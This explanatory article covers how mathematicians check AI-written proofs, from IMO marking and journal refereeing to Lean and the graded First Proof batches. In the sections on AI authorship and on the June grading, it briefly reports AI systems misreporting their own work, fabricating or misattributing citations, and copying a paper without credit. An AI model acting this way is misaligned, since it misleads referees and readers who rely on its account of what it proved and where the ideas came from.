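# How mathematicians check AI-written proofs of research-level results

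## What it means to check a research proof

A mathematical proof is a written argument that starts from definitions and established results and reaches a new statement through steps that each follow from what came before. To check a proof is to read each step and decide whether it holds. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write proofs for research-level problems, meaning questions that arose in mathematicians' own work. Some of these problems already have an unpublished solution, and others are open, which means that nobody is known to have solved them. The checkers, usually experts in the relevant field, must decide whether the argument is correct and complete, whether the text credits the earlier work behind it, and whether the result is new.

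### Proofs, lemmas and gaps

Take the claim that n³ − n is a multiple of 24 for every odd integer n. A short proof might run as follows.

The expression factors as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), a product of three consecutive integers. Because n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, so the product is a multiple of 4. One of any three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3, and two of these are even, so the product is also a multiple of 6. Since 4 × 6 = 24, the product is a multiple of 24.

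The claim is true for every odd number n. For n = 3, 5 and 7, the expression equals 24, 120 and 336. But the last step does not follow, because 12 is a multiple of both 4 and 6 but not of 24. Mathematicians call this a gap, meaning a step that the written argument does not justify, whether or not the step is true. A person has to read the argument to find the gap, because testing the claim on a computer for a million odd numbers would reveal nothing wrong.

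The repair also uses the fact that n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and their product is a multiple of 8. The whole product is therefore a multiple of both 8 and 3. By a standard theorem, if two integers with no common factor larger than 1 both divide a number, then their product divides it too, so the whole product is a multiple of 8 × 3 = 24.

An author might prove the observation about consecutive even numbers separately, as a lemma, which is a smaller result used to prove a larger theorem. The theorem about common factors is an imported lemma, which the author takes from the literature without proving it again. A checker has to look up an imported lemma and compare its conditions with how the author uses it. Without the condition "no common factor", this lemma becomes the false principle behind the bad step in the first version. AI systems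 make the same kind of mistake in research mathematics, citing a published result as if it were stronger than it is, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

### How a competition marks proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for pre-university students, who write proofs for six problems over two days. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), countries submit proposed problems with solutions. The markers, called coordinators, therefore have a reference solution, a known correct proof, before any student sits the exam. They also have a marking scheme that the Jury, mainly the national team leaders, approves in advance. Each answer earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7. The student's team leader and two coordinators read the answer separately, then meet to agree on the score.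 If they cannot agree, the case goes to the captain for that problem, then to the chief coordinator and finally to the Jury.

In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, vEnhance (2025), a coordinator at both Olympiads, describes how much of the work comes before the exam papers arrive. All the coordinators for a problem try it before they write the marking scheme. For a 2024 problem about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters, they classified every strategy that used the fewest possible attempts. They could then plan for nearly anything a correct answer might contain, and most scripts scored 0, 1 or 7. The 2025 scheme was less complete. After reading about 100 scripts that year, vEnhance wished it had covered some mistakes that turned up, such as a construction that failed at only one value.

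Middle scores are uncommon in this kind of marking. The *Captain guidance* for graders at USEMO, a similar contest in the United States, gives an essentially solved problem 5 to 7 points and an unsolved one 0 to 2. A proof with a small gap loses a point or two, and one that lacks the main idea gets almost nothing.

### AI answers at the 2025 Olympiad

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI system had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's IMO problems, enough for a gold medal. IMO coordinators graded Google's answers by the criteria they used for students, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Scientific American reported that three former IMO medalists graded OpenAI's answers. The three worked independently and settled each score by unanimous agreement, according to an OpenAI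 statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

Another coordinator was sceptical of any claim that coordinators had verified AI results. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to judge scripts on the spot. Students' marks depend on confidential marking schemes, arguments from team leaders and discussion among coordinators, and a quick reading at a party includes none of these. The post names no company, so it does not directly contradict Google's account. Its objection also applies more to partial marks than to full ones, since most of this process exists to keep partial credit consistent. A score of 35 meant five complete solutions and no marks for the sixth problem. Both companies published their proofs, and a commenter who read the answers to three of the problems expected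 all three to receive full marks.

Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO's official marking covered only the text of the answers, not the system or process that produced them. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organisation could not validate how much computing the companies used or whether people had helped. Riehl adds that such systems often write several solutions and submit the one they rate best, which no student can do. These doubts affect what we can infer about the AI system from its score, but a proof's correctness does not depend on how it was found.

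### Refereeing a paper and refereeing an AI proof

A journal editor sends a submitted paper to one or more referees, experts who report on whether the proof is correct and what must change. The referees have no reference solution, because the paper is supposed to contain the first proof of its result, but the author can answer their questions and fix the errors they find. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, after seven years of work, a reviewer found a significant flaw that took Wiles another year to repair, as Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* recounts. A journal usually accepts a paper as it stands, accepts it after minor revisions, requests major revisions, or rejects it. Journals commonly accept a proof after minor revisions when its flaws are small and easy to patch, according to Scientific American.

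First Proof, a project in which mathematicians use problems they have solved but not published to test AI systems, adopted this scale for its second batch in June 2026. Anna Gilbert compares the grading to editorial refereeing in *First Proof, Second Proof*. Most of the last column below comes from the rules in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026).

| | Competition answer (IMO) | Journal paper | AI proof of a research result (First Proof, second batch) |
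|---|---|---|---|
| Does the checker have a reference solution? | Yes, along with a marking scheme | No | Yes, because the problems were solved but unpublished. For an open problem there is none |
| Who answers questions about the text? | The team leader, who explains the student's work and translates it if necessary | The author, through the editor | Nobody. The AI system gets no further input after the problem. Referees may ask each other for clarification |
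| What scale do checkers use? | Whole points from 0 to 7 | Accept, minor revisions, major revisions or reject | Essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject |
| How long is the text? | What a student can write by hand when three problems share four and a half hours | No general limit; often dozens of pages | Up to 12 pages |
| What follows from the verdict? | Points towards a medal | Publication or refusal; other mathematicians may build on a published result | A published grade for the AI system. If the problem was open, acceptance also adds a result that others may use |

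An IMO coordinator can prepare for the likely answers and, when a script is unclear, ask the student's team leader to point to the line with the key step, but the referee of an AI proof has to work out the author's intention from the page. Riehl describes a comparable case among humans, in which a stranger sends a letter that claims to contain a proof. The letter might be brilliant or nonsense, and Riehl would have to spend hours on every line to find out.

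A missed error also has wider consequences in research than at the Olympiad. A generous mark at the Olympiad may change who gets a medal, but nobody uses a student's solution to prove a new theorem. Mathematicians do build on published results, so an error in one can spread to every later paper that relies on it.

### What Lean does

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the statement and the proof, usually with commands called tactics, which fill in routine steps. A small core program called the kernel then checks the resulting proof in full detail. According to the Lean manual, the kernel only checks proofs, and because it also checks whatever the tactics produce, a faulty tactic cannot make the system unsound. Lean would reject the first proof above at its last line. To get from "4 divides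 it and 6 divides it" to "24 divides it", the author would have to prove that 4 and 6 have no common factor, which is false because both are divisible by 2.

Formalization, the translation of a statement or proof into such a language, can itself introduce errors. Suppose someone formalizing the example writes "n = 4k + 1 for some integer k" where the original has "n is odd". Lean will accept a correct proof of this narrower statement, but that proof doesn't cover n = 3 or n = 7. According to Lean's manual, a reader who relies on the check mark beside a finished theorem must believe that the formal statement has the intended meaning and trust the people who wrote the imported libraries. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) add in *From Solvers to Research* that acceptance does not show that a result is new or important. Lean can replace most of the line-by-line reading, but someone still has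 to read the definitions and the statement, and search the literature.

### Solved problems and open problems

The organisers of First Proof deliberately chose problems with known answers. For the first batch, in February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, collected ten questions they had already answered, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never been made public. Most of the questions came from lemmas in larger works. Anyone who has the answer to a question knows at least what a correct proof must conclude, and that alone can be enough to reject a wrong one. One problem in the second batch asked whether a certain kind of structure exists. It does, but one AI system tried to prove that it does not, and both referees recommended rejection.

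The reference solution is less help when an AI system gets the answer right. Abouzaid and Blumberg's group thought a human expert had to do the grading because a true statement may have several proofs and a false one several counterexamples. In the second batch, AI systems found arguments for three of the ten problems that differed from the human solutions. One of these, in the theory of random processes, was correct and new to the referees. A referee has to follow the reasoning in a proof like that, and cannot mark it by comparing it line by line with the organisers' version. The known solution still gives some idea of where the difficulty lies. If it needs a delicate estimate at a point that the AI proof covers in one sentence, the referee knows to check that sentence carefully.

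When a problem is open, nobody knows beforehand whether the statement is true, so the checker can't spot a bad proof by its wrong conclusion, and nobody can say for certain which step should be hard. A reader can often verify a finite counterexample by direct calculation, without knowing how the system found it, but a long general argument allows no such shortcut. The checker also has to find out whether the answer was already in the literature, a question First Proof's organisers tried to settle when they chose their problems.

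### From competitions to open problems

At the 2024 Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal result. Experts first translated the problems into formal languages, and the systems then needed two to three days. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, so software did most of the checking. The gold-medal systems of 2025 read and answered the problems in ordinary language within the students' time limit. That made them easier to use, but it meant that people again had to check the proofs themselves.

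By July 2026 the Olympiad could measure little further progress by AI systems. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, two Chinese technology companies, each announced a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Human marking still made a difference to weaker entries. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. The AI models its developers used to estimate the marks gave credit to its proofs for Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each of those proofs a single point.

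Research problems had by then become the main test. OpenAI published its attempts at First Proof's first batch in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In May one of the company's models solved an 80-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős, as Nature reported. In August OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems with proofs in Lean. Mathematicians still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted. Later releases contained hundreds of manuscripts at once.

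## Why the trust that journals rely on does not carry over to AI-written proofs

Journals were receiving more proofs than referees could read line by line long before AI systems wrote any. Referees therefore trust the author on some points and check others, and most mathematicians think this works reasonably well. That trust depends on what a human author has done, such as learning the field and working through the steps. An AI-written proof can look the same on the page even if nobody has learned the field or worked through the steps.

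### How referees choose what to read closely

*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and eight people who worked for publishers, and on about 100 referee reports on correctness. Most journals ask a single referee to check a paper's proofs, which typically takes eight to ten hours and sometimes weeks.

Many of the interviewees said they look for the main structure of the argument rather than reading a paper line by line, then separate the steps they could carry out themselves from those they could not. One opened a 70-page paper at page 37, having thought about the problem before and knowing where the difficulty had to be. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and simply believed the second part because it was very plausible. Referees slow down when something looks wrong, such as a result that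 seems too strong for its methods. One interviewee watches for places where the writing suddenly becomes careless and would want every word checked from there on.

The author's name matters too, since referees in mathematics usually know it. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent a questionnaire to 27 editors and received 13 replies. Six editors wanted the referee to check all proofs in detail, though one of them admitted being happy with a referee who checked some. Five wanted only some checked. Another editor wrote that almost nothing needs checking when the author is well known, but insisted on a full check of good results from a less familiar author. On average, the editors thought 52% of referees did a good job of checking correctness.

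Thirteen replies are very few, but Greiffenhagen's interviews support the same conclusion, as do the philosopher Line Edslev Andersen's interviews with seven mathematicians, which Greiffenhagen summarises. However, referees who trust a known author within that author's own area read more carefully when the author works outside it. Some authors are also known for sloppy papers, and an expert who gives a journal a quick first opinion may warn the editor about them.

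Referees also have to decide how to treat missing steps. Authors deliberately omit routine details because a proof that included everything would be too long to follow. Geist and colleagues use a distinction that the philosopher Don Fallis drew in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs* (2003). A gap is "enthymematic" if the author worked through the details and cut them for brevity or style, and "untraversed" if the author never tried to verify directly that each step follows from earlier ones. Mathematicians accept some gaps of both kinds, and a reader often cannot tell them apart, since either may appear as "by a standard argument".

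A referee who gets stuck can ask the author. Everyone Greiffenhagen interviewed held that the author, who knows the paper far better than anyone else, is mainly responsible for its correctness. Nick Katz, a referee of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, often emailed Wiles questions, and Wiles could easily answer most of them. One question that Wiles could not answer exposed the flaw in the 1993 version. Katz had missed that flaw when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof earlier.

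Authors find many errors without prompting. One interviewee withdrew a paper from *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal, at the last stage before printing, after noticing a serious mistake that the referee had missed. Other mathematicians find more errors after publication, usually when they try to use the result. Many mathematicians want to know that several experts have checked a proof before they rely on it. According to *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020), this makes sense because experts with different backgrounds check a proof in different ways, so each additional reader makes a substantial undetected error less likely.

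### The refereeing of the Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture (1611) is the claim that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a pyramid of cannonballs, which fills about 74% of it. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof consisting of a long text and three major pieces of computer code. It was a hard case for every shortcut that referees use.

A panel of twelve referees worked on the review for years until they were exhausted and quit, as Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. Much of the work took place in a three-year university seminar. The reviewers tested specific assertions and found them essentially correct in every case, according to an editors' foreword quoted by Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009) in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. This strongly convinced them that the approach was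 right, but a human reader could not reliably check every step.

The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after submission, although the referees had not completely certified it. At the same time, the editors of the *Annals of Mathematics* issued a policy on computer-assisted proofs. Under the policy, referees might not check the computer part line by line, but they would examine what the authors had done to prevent errors.

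Hales had meanwhile started a project to check the whole proof with proof assistants, partly out of frustration with the delay. A large team finished it in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant error was an incomplete argument in the "main estimate", the most technically challenging part of the original text, and the team had to supply a new argument. The theorem held, but the team had formalized a heavily rewritten version of the proof, so they could not say that the original was free of errors.

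The reviewers' spot checks led them to the right conclusion about the theorem but missed a real gap in its proof. Repairing the gap depended on people who understood the argument and had a reason to keep working on it. Ferguson and Hales took full responsibility for any errors in the original, and Hales spent years revising the text. If a referee gives up on an AI-written manuscript of similar length, there may be no author who understands the proof and will keep working on it.

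### What changes when an AI system writes the proof

A mathematician's earlier papers are evidence about the next one because the same person worked out both. If an AI system wrote the new proof, the submitter's record says much less about it. The system's own record is also an uncertain guide. Tamara Kolda, who contributed a problem to First Proof's first batch, is vice president for publications at the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. In February 2026, Kolda reported in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that AI systems could do astonishing work on one day and misreport what they had done on another. Companies have since released stronger models, but a new model may be only a few weeks old, whereas a referee who trusts a specialist on one kind of argument has years of that specialist's papers to go on.

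Good writing is also weaker evidence of a sound proof than it used to be. An author who could explain a technical argument in the right vocabulary had usually spent years with the subject, but an AI system can write equally polished prose whether or not the argument is sound. Kolda describes "initially plausible answers that unravel as one digs into the details". If the text is equally polished throughout, a referee can't look for careless passages as a sign of where the errors might be.

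In Buzzard's *Discussion* (2025), a Lean community forum thread about AI-written proofs, Emily Riehl argued that there is more evidence for a human proof than appears in the paper. A missing argument can often be supplied later, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said that people looking for a proof try several strategies and learn from the failures, and that some of what they learn affects how they present the result. He added that a machine-generated proof may be completely correct and still lack this insight.

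The difference matters most where the text leaves something out. When a specialist writes that an estimate follows by a standard argument, the referee can reasonably assume that the specialist has carried out such arguments before and could do so again. In an AI-written proof, the same phrase may replace the hardest step, which perhaps nobody has worked through. A referee who skims the plausible parts would miss it. References also need careful checking. Kolda sees papers at SIAM with fabricated citations and, less obviously, missing citations or incoherent reasoning, all of which take editors and referees extra effort to detect.

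The person who submits an AI-written proof may be unable to help check it. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website of Paul Erdős's problems, described the extreme case in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. People without much mathematical background ask an AI system to generate a proof, check it and write the paper, then post the result, which runs to 100 to 200 pages. Bloom said that no human has read these papers or will read them.

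If a referee sent a question like Katz's to one of these submitters, the submitter could only pass it to the AI system. The reply might well be correct, but the referee would have to check it as carefully as the original. Human authors cause some of this trouble too. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees complained that authors who fill a gap often end up changing things everywhere, and one referee warned in a report that another careless revision would be the last they would read.

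A proof written in formal code still needs someone who understands the work. In November 2025 Eric Vergo, a former Apple engineer, spent about 100 hours prompting an AI coding tool to produce a Lean project about a known relationship between certain polynomials and roots of unity. The tool wrote more than 3,000 lines of Lean and a research paper. Lean accepted the code, but Vergo did not feel qualified to judge whether it captured the intended idea, and warned that the accompanying files were full of errors, such as improper citations. Vergo had been careless on purpose, to show how convincing such a project could look.

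### The Leiden Declaration and publishers' rules

Some mathematicians want rules that make a human author responsible for every AI-assisted proof. After a conference in Leiden in September 2025, a working group of 16 people drew up recommendations and published them in June 2026 as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the discipline's worldwide body, endorsed the text. Gizmodo reported more than 130 signatories at publication, and the number later passed 2,600. Christoph Sorger, the IMU's secretary general, did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence.

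The central recommendation is that human authors alone remain responsible for the correctness of the arguments and the accuracy of the citations. The group also asks authors to do the following:

- Include a section in each paper that discloses which automated tools they used.
- Give precise and complete references, with formal proofs where feasible, to make the referee's work easier.
- Make an active effort to find the earlier work behind an AI-assisted result, and say so in the paper if they cannot credit it satisfactorily.
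- Give credit for results to people and not to automated systems.

Referees who use AI should follow the publisher's rules, be open about how they used it, and take responsibility for any significant recommendation they make.

The group suggests that mathematical societies adopt stricter standards for results that come from automated tools. These could include a human description of the central arguments, formal verification where appropriate, or an outside review before submission. The group also wants results to keep appearing in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books, and doesn't consider press releases and blog posts a substitute.

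A human-written description of the central argument would help most with the "standard argument" problem, because a person has to understand the hard step to explain it. But a submitter could ask an AI system to write that description too. The declaration is also not binding, so its effect depends on what journals and societies do with it.

By the time the declaration appeared, many journals and publishers already had guidelines on disclosing the use of automated tools, and SIAM, the American Mathematical Society and the IMU's publishing committee had issued related material. Greiffenhagen's interviewees explained that some journals also reject any paper that relies on a result not yet accepted for publication. This rule applies to all results, so an author who built on an AI-written proof available only on a company's website could not publish in those journals.

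arXiv, the server where mathematicians post papers before peer review, began to restrict other kinds of writing in 2025. According to the mathematician Timothy Chow, in Buzzard's thread, its computer science section started rejecting review articles and position papers because language models had made them too easy to produce. A paper with a new proof is neither of these, so that restriction does not help with the manuscripts Bloom describes.

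Riehl had proposed a much stricter rule, under which mathematicians would not accept AI-generated text as a proof until a proof assistant had verified it, and acknowledged that this was deliberately a higher standard than the one for human proofs. Chow sympathised but saw two difficulties. Many proofs are partly human and partly computer-generated, so nobody can cleanly separate the proofs the rule would cover from those it would not. The rule would also reward dishonesty, because an author could avoid what might be months of work with a proof assistant by lying about using a language model. Another participant, Jason Rute, had met a doctoral student who got a key idea for a thesis from a language model and did not want to admit it.

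Tao suggested a compromise in which authors formalize only an especially intricate part of the argument and justify the rest in the usual way. He also wanted them to share more of their exchanges with AI systems. Vergo thought such records could give AI-written proofs an advantage, since a computer can store every failed attempt while people forget theirs. Chow replied that a record of every dead end can make a proof harder to understand.

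### Objections to the argument from trust

Human papers contain many errors too. Greiffenhagen repeats a former *Mathematical Reviews* editor's half-joking estimate that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed, and mentions a 1935 work that identified 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. If any error disqualified a proof, much of the literature would be disqualified. But experts can often repair these errors, as Hales's team did hundreds of times. In *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, D'Alessandro (2023) calls a proof "fixable" if other experts can correct its mistakes. Riehl argues, roughly, that human proofs are usually fixable and that only experiments can show whether AI proofs are too.

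The comparison also shows a weakness in journal refereeing. A referee who believes half a paper because it looks plausible is taking a risk, whoever wrote it. Two experts who read an AI-written proof from beginning to end have checked it more thoroughly than referees check many published papers.

Chow raised a more basic objection, that the origin of an argument no longer matters once mathematicians have vetted it properly. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran holds that an acceptable proof must be "transferable". D'Alessandro explains this to mean that a typical expert can become convinced of the theorem from the text and prior knowledge alone. A referee applying this standard does not need to know anything about the author. Some referees already work this way, at least officially, since the American Mathematical Society introduced double-blind review at two of its journals in 2022.

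This objection holds for a proof that has been fully checked, but referees use the author's record earlier, to decide which parts they can leave unchecked. Without that record they have to read more, as they do when a journal hides a human author's name.

AI proofs can also meet the standards of leading journals. After OpenAI released its solution to Erdős's unit distance problem in May 2026, the mathematician Tim Gowers said that he would have recommended acceptance if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals*. The only named author was "OpenAI", but readers did not have to take the proof on trust, because nine mathematicians commented on its correctness in a companion paper and presented a streamlined version. Their work is a good reason to believe this proof, but it does not justify checking the next AI proof less carefully.

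Finally, a named person can take responsibility for a proof that an AI system found. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, studies an AI system's ideas until they make sense to him, then simplifies and generalises them. Liam Price, who uses AI systems to work on Erdős problems, admits he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the answers. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, helped him find mathematicians willing to check them, and in May 2026 the two co-authored, with Tao and others, a paper that resolved one of the problems. Barreto had also publicly admitted the error when an earlier claimed first for AI turned out to repeat a result from 1977.

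A referee can treat papers like these much like any other, because someone can answer questions about the proof. An author's signature gives little assurance if the author doesn't understand the proof. Greiffenhagen's interviewees already disapproved of authors who wait for a journal to confirm results they will not vouch for themselves. Rute worried about the less obvious case of someone who rewrites an AI proof in their own words and only thinks they understand it. The referee might not discover this until the author fails to answer a question about the hard step.

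## How studies have mathematicians grade AI proofs

The result of a study that tests AI systems on research mathematics depends on who grades the proofs, what the graders know about the problem and which faults they count as fatal. The First Proof project took a different approach to grading in each of its three batches of ten unpublished problems. In February 2026 nobody gave grades. In June, referees sorted the proofs into four categories, and in October they gave marks that could be negative.

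### February 2026: an open trial without grades

The organisers of the first batch tested about 20 questions on AI models over a few weeks and kept ten. They kept a question only if a model could restate it in its own words from a one-page statement, and if the tests turned up no earlier answer that the questioner had missed. They then published the ten questions and gave everyone about a week to try them with any AI system, while keeping the answers encrypted.

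Participants ran their own tests and posted the results, and mathematicians discussed them on a public message board. In the accompanying paper, Abouzaid and colleagues declined to call the questions a benchmark, because ten were too few and they had specified no formal grading scheme. The organisers soon found some of the posted solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. In some cases they also couldn't tell how much of the work came from the AI and how much from the mathematicians guiding it.

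If experts agree that a proof posted in an open trial is correct, the trial still shows that some mixture of people and software could produce it within a week. But nobody had to report failed attempts, so the trial could not give a success rate. It also could not show what the software would have done alone. First Proof kept the open format for a smaller public set of problems planned for the summer, and asked participants to post complete transcripts and a record of the resources they used.

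### June 2026: referees and four verdicts

For the second batch, First Proof ran every system itself. It tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which got one prompt per problem, and three harnesses, which are programs that call an AI model many times to plan, write and check an answer. Academic teams built the harnesses. ProofCouncil came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Momus from Princeton. Each system had 24 hours and no human input after it received the problems. The organisers accepted only publicly available models and harnesses whose code they could publish. These rules let them describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed", but excluded models that companies had not yet released.

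With each problem, the contributors had to supply in advance a complete proof of at most eight pages and a statement of how new the argument was and how hard they thought the problem was. These statements make it harder to change the assessment of a problem's difficulty after seeing how the AI systems did. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who contributed Problem 8, gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60 to 70% chance of finding the right construction and a 40 to 50% chance of verifying it clearly, but none of the four systems passed. Sucharit Sarkar and two co-authors had found a counterexample for Problem 7 within a few hours, and all four systems also found one.

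The contributors also suggested referees. First Proof recruited three for each problem, 30 in all, and most of the grading took place at a two-day meeting at Harvard. The editors replaced the systems' names with random animal names such as Ocelot and Marmot. They assigned each answer to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. Each referee had to judge the answer independently, and the editorial board then combined the reports into a single verdict. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tabulated the referees' 100 recommendations on 39 answers in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. Their group includes several developers of the UCLA harness.

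The animal names hid which system had written each answer. This mattered because OpenAI and Anthropic had donated to First Proof, and such donations helped pay for the problems and the grading. The referees still knew that the proofs were AI-written. The contributors' own proofs had gone to a separate referee beforehand, and some contributors revised theirs after the report. The AI systems had no chance to revise, so the June results don't show how a human first draft would have scored on the same scale.

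Referees chose among four recommendations, which Abouzaid and colleagues defined as follows:

- **Essentially flawless:** any disagreement is about style.
- **Minor revisions:** the proof has a few errors that are readily corrected.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but a flaw in carrying it out would take significant work to address.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

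Some referees asked where the boundaries between grades lay. For an answer with a mathematical error or gap, the editors told them to imagine a mathematician with the relevant knowledge repairing it. The revisions were minor if the referee was confident that the repair wouldn't need review, and major if someone would have to check it. By this test, the gap in the proof that n³ − n is a multiple of 24 for every odd n would be minor, since anyone who knows elementary number theory can replace the bad step with the argument about 8 and 3.

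The editors added a rule that a comprehensible and mathematically correct proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its exposition or citations. One answer that passed was adapted, in places line by line, from a contributor's published paper that it did not cite. The editors noted that a journal would probably have rejected the answer at once if a human had submitted it.

First Proof counted the top two categories as passes. The verdicts fell out like this:

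| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 (no output on one problem) |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| All answers | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | 17 of 39 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. For two others, the best answer was judged to need major revisions, and no system made substantial progress on Problem 4, which is in metric geometry. According to Nature, this was the first test in which mathematicians formally graded answers to research-level problems that were absent from the training data.

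An answer could pass in June and still contain mistakes. According to the recommendations in the UCLA group's table, at least one referee flagged a mathematical error or gap in nine of the 17 passing answers. Some of these flags were minor. For example, one step that a referee found unclear followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. Still, when a journal asks for "minor revisions", the author makes the corrections. The AI systems had no chance to revise their answers, so a pass means that a referee believed an expert could make the corrections.

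The lowest category, "reject", also covered answers of very different quality. On Problem 4, ProofCouncil made some progress and stated clearly that it had not proved the result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that matched the problem almost exactly but was not in the paper it named. Both answers got "reject". A referee would much rather receive the first, but the June scale gave no credit for admitting failure.

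### October 2026: three scores and negative marks

In its third batch, First Proof (2026) introduced negative marks to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. About 30 referees, who again did most of their work during a two-day meeting, gave each answer separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. They worked double blind, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). The page limit for the human proofs rose from eight in June to 12.

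Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5. Scores of 1, 1 and 0 would pass with an average of 0.67, but scores of 1, 1 and −1 would fail with an average of 0.33. An average is easier to reproduce than an editorial decision, but it gives equal weight to a referee who has found a fatal error and one who has missed it. The June editors, by contrast, could read the reasons in each report before they decided.

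First Proof tested five systems:

| System | Developer | Base model | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Academic team | Several, chiefly from OpenAI and Anthropic | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (five problems left blank) |
| Humanize | Independent team | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

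Every answer from Humanize contained major errors. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one of the other systems, if faults in citation and exposition are ignored.

The separate scores showed those faults, whereas under June's minimum standard an answer that had them could simply pass. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and in seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for exposition, though it was the best system in the test. The first score is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but someone deciding whether to publish the text needs all three.

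These scores measure whole systems and are weaker evidence about the models inside them. MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did by itself, while ProofCouncil, which used it along with other models, solved two more. Jiang and colleagues note in their paper on graph memory that ProofCouncil, GPT-6 Astra and MerLean ran with web search and the other two did not, so some of the gap between Siege and GPT-6 Astra may come from access to the literature.

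Ten problems are also too few to separate systems of similar strength. ProofCouncil solved three problems that GPT-6 Astra missed, and GPT-6 Astra solved the only one that ProofCouncil missed. If the two were equally likely to come out ahead on each of these four problems, a split of 3 to 1 or more lopsided, in either direction, would occur 10 times in 16. The evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than Humanize is much stronger. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems that Humanize missed, and Humanize solved none that GPT-6 Astra missed. If those two were equally good, a 7 to 0 split in either direction would occur 2 times in 128.

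### Two more problems or three

In its October announcement, First Proof said that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model had each answered two more problems correctly than in the previous batch. The published figures match this for OpenAI, with five passes for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June and seven for GPT-6 Astra in October. But ProofCouncil went from six passes to nine, a gain of three.

The likely explanation is Problem 6 of the June batch, where ProofCouncil produced no output because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors until the harness's time limit ran out. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, ProofCouncil's main base model, was graded "essentially flawless" on that problem. ProofCouncil had done at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem, so Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that it would have received the same verdict. Counting the missing answer as a pass brings ProofCouncil's June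 total to seven and makes the gain two. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* seems to have treated the missing answer the same way, since it reported that the best model got "six or seven" problems basically right. The October announcement doesn't explain its count, so this explanation is an inference.

The gain, whether counted as two or three, is a poor measure of progress because the problems were different, the human proofs could be longer, and a pass depended on the editors' reading of the reports in June but on an average in October. In their survey of AI and formal mathematics, Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling the two batches. GPT-6 Astra may well be much better at mathematics than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, but showing this would require giving both models the same problems and the same referees.

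### When it pays to leave a problem blank

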